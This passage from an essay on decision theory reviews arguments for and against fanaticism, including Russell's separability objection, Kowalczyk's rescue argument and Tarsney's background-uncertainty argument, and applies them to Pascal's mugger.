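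In a related argument, the donor is very unsure how much value there was in some ancient civilisation. When she adds this uncertainty to both options, the research may have a better chance than the bednets of reaching each possible level of total value, in which case she should choose the research. But if she rejects fanaticism, she might choose the bednets once she knew the true figure, whatever it was. Wilkinson argues that she would then be making a judgement she knows she would reject if she learned more.

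Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by the argument about learning or by a similar one from Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies. The galaxies argument relies on *separability*, the principle that adding the same distant lives to two options does not change which is better. Russell shows that it conflicts with a very weak rule about risk. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and an identical W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

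But an extra coin flip can link the lotteries. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each still has the right probabilities, and together they always create twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W would then have to be better than X and Y together, even though both pairs create the same number of lives in every possible case. Russell also shows that weaker versions of these principles can still support fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions elsewhere, and says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

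Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends fanaticism for rescues only. Suppose a captain can head for a small island with one person on it, which she is certain to reach, or a large island with four people, which she has a one in three chance of reaching. If she has no idea who is on which island, each of the five people has a 3 in 15 chance of rescue if she heads for the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if she heads for the large one, so the large island is better for everybody. It shouldn't matter which people she saves, so the large island is also better if she does know who is where. The same reasoning works for any chance of reaching the large island, however small, provided enough people are there.

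I find this the most persuasive of the arguments because each person gets a better chance of the same benefit, and no one has to trade a large benefit for a small chance of a larger one. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* takes the other side, arguing that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible ways of rejecting it, and that others raise difficulties for fanatics too.

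### A fanatic facing the mugger

None of these arguments shows that a fanatic must pay the mugger. They involve a choice between a sure good and a tiny chance of a much greater one, on the assumption that nothing equally bad might happen instead. A fanatic who maximises expected utility and thinks that p equals q gives the mugger's offer no value, so she keeps her five dollars.

An agent with no limit on her utilities, no threshold for probabilities and nothing like the leverage penalty needs p and q to be equal far more than other agents do. Any positive remainder after the two possibilities cancel will make her pay once the stake is large enough. She therefore needs an argument like Greaves's that still holds given whatever evidence the mugger's words provide.

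Kowalczyk suggests a more modest reason for a fanatic to hesitate. Suppose a reliable expert tells her that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert's margin of error is 1 in 100 quadrillion, the donation saves between 0.25 and 2.25 lives in expectation, so she can't be sure that it is better than saving one life for certain. If there is also an opposite possibility with the same estimate and margin of error, the expected net effect could range from two lives saved to two lives lost. This explains why she might be unsure which choice is right, but it doesn't let her ignore the matter, because her doubts about the two sides would still have to balance exactly.

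Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. His main argument against full fanaticism is that a fanatic would prefer some lotteries to every prize they could give her. If she is offered such a lottery and may swap her prize, after seeing it, for a ticket in a fresh lottery, she knows she will always swap. She will therefore choose in advance a slightly worse version of the first lottery that does not allow swaps, even though she could have taken the better version and kept the prize.

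Tarsney also argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world often makes the fanatic's choice right for everybody. We do not know how much happiness and suffering there has been on Earth, and the middle half of our estimates probably spans the equivalent of at least billions of human lives. With that much uncertainty, an option with greater expected value can also have a better chance of reaching every level of total value, in which case even a cautious agent should choose it. Under his assumptions, when the stake is enormous, this happens if the difference in probability is larger than roughly the sure benefit divided by that range.

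The mugger asks for five dollars, which could save about 1/700 of a life if saving one costs about $3,500. An agent with a range of a billion lives would have to pay if the remainder were above about one in 700 billion and the stake were large enough. If the remainder were 10⁻²⁰, this argument would not require her to pay, however many lives the mugger says he can save.
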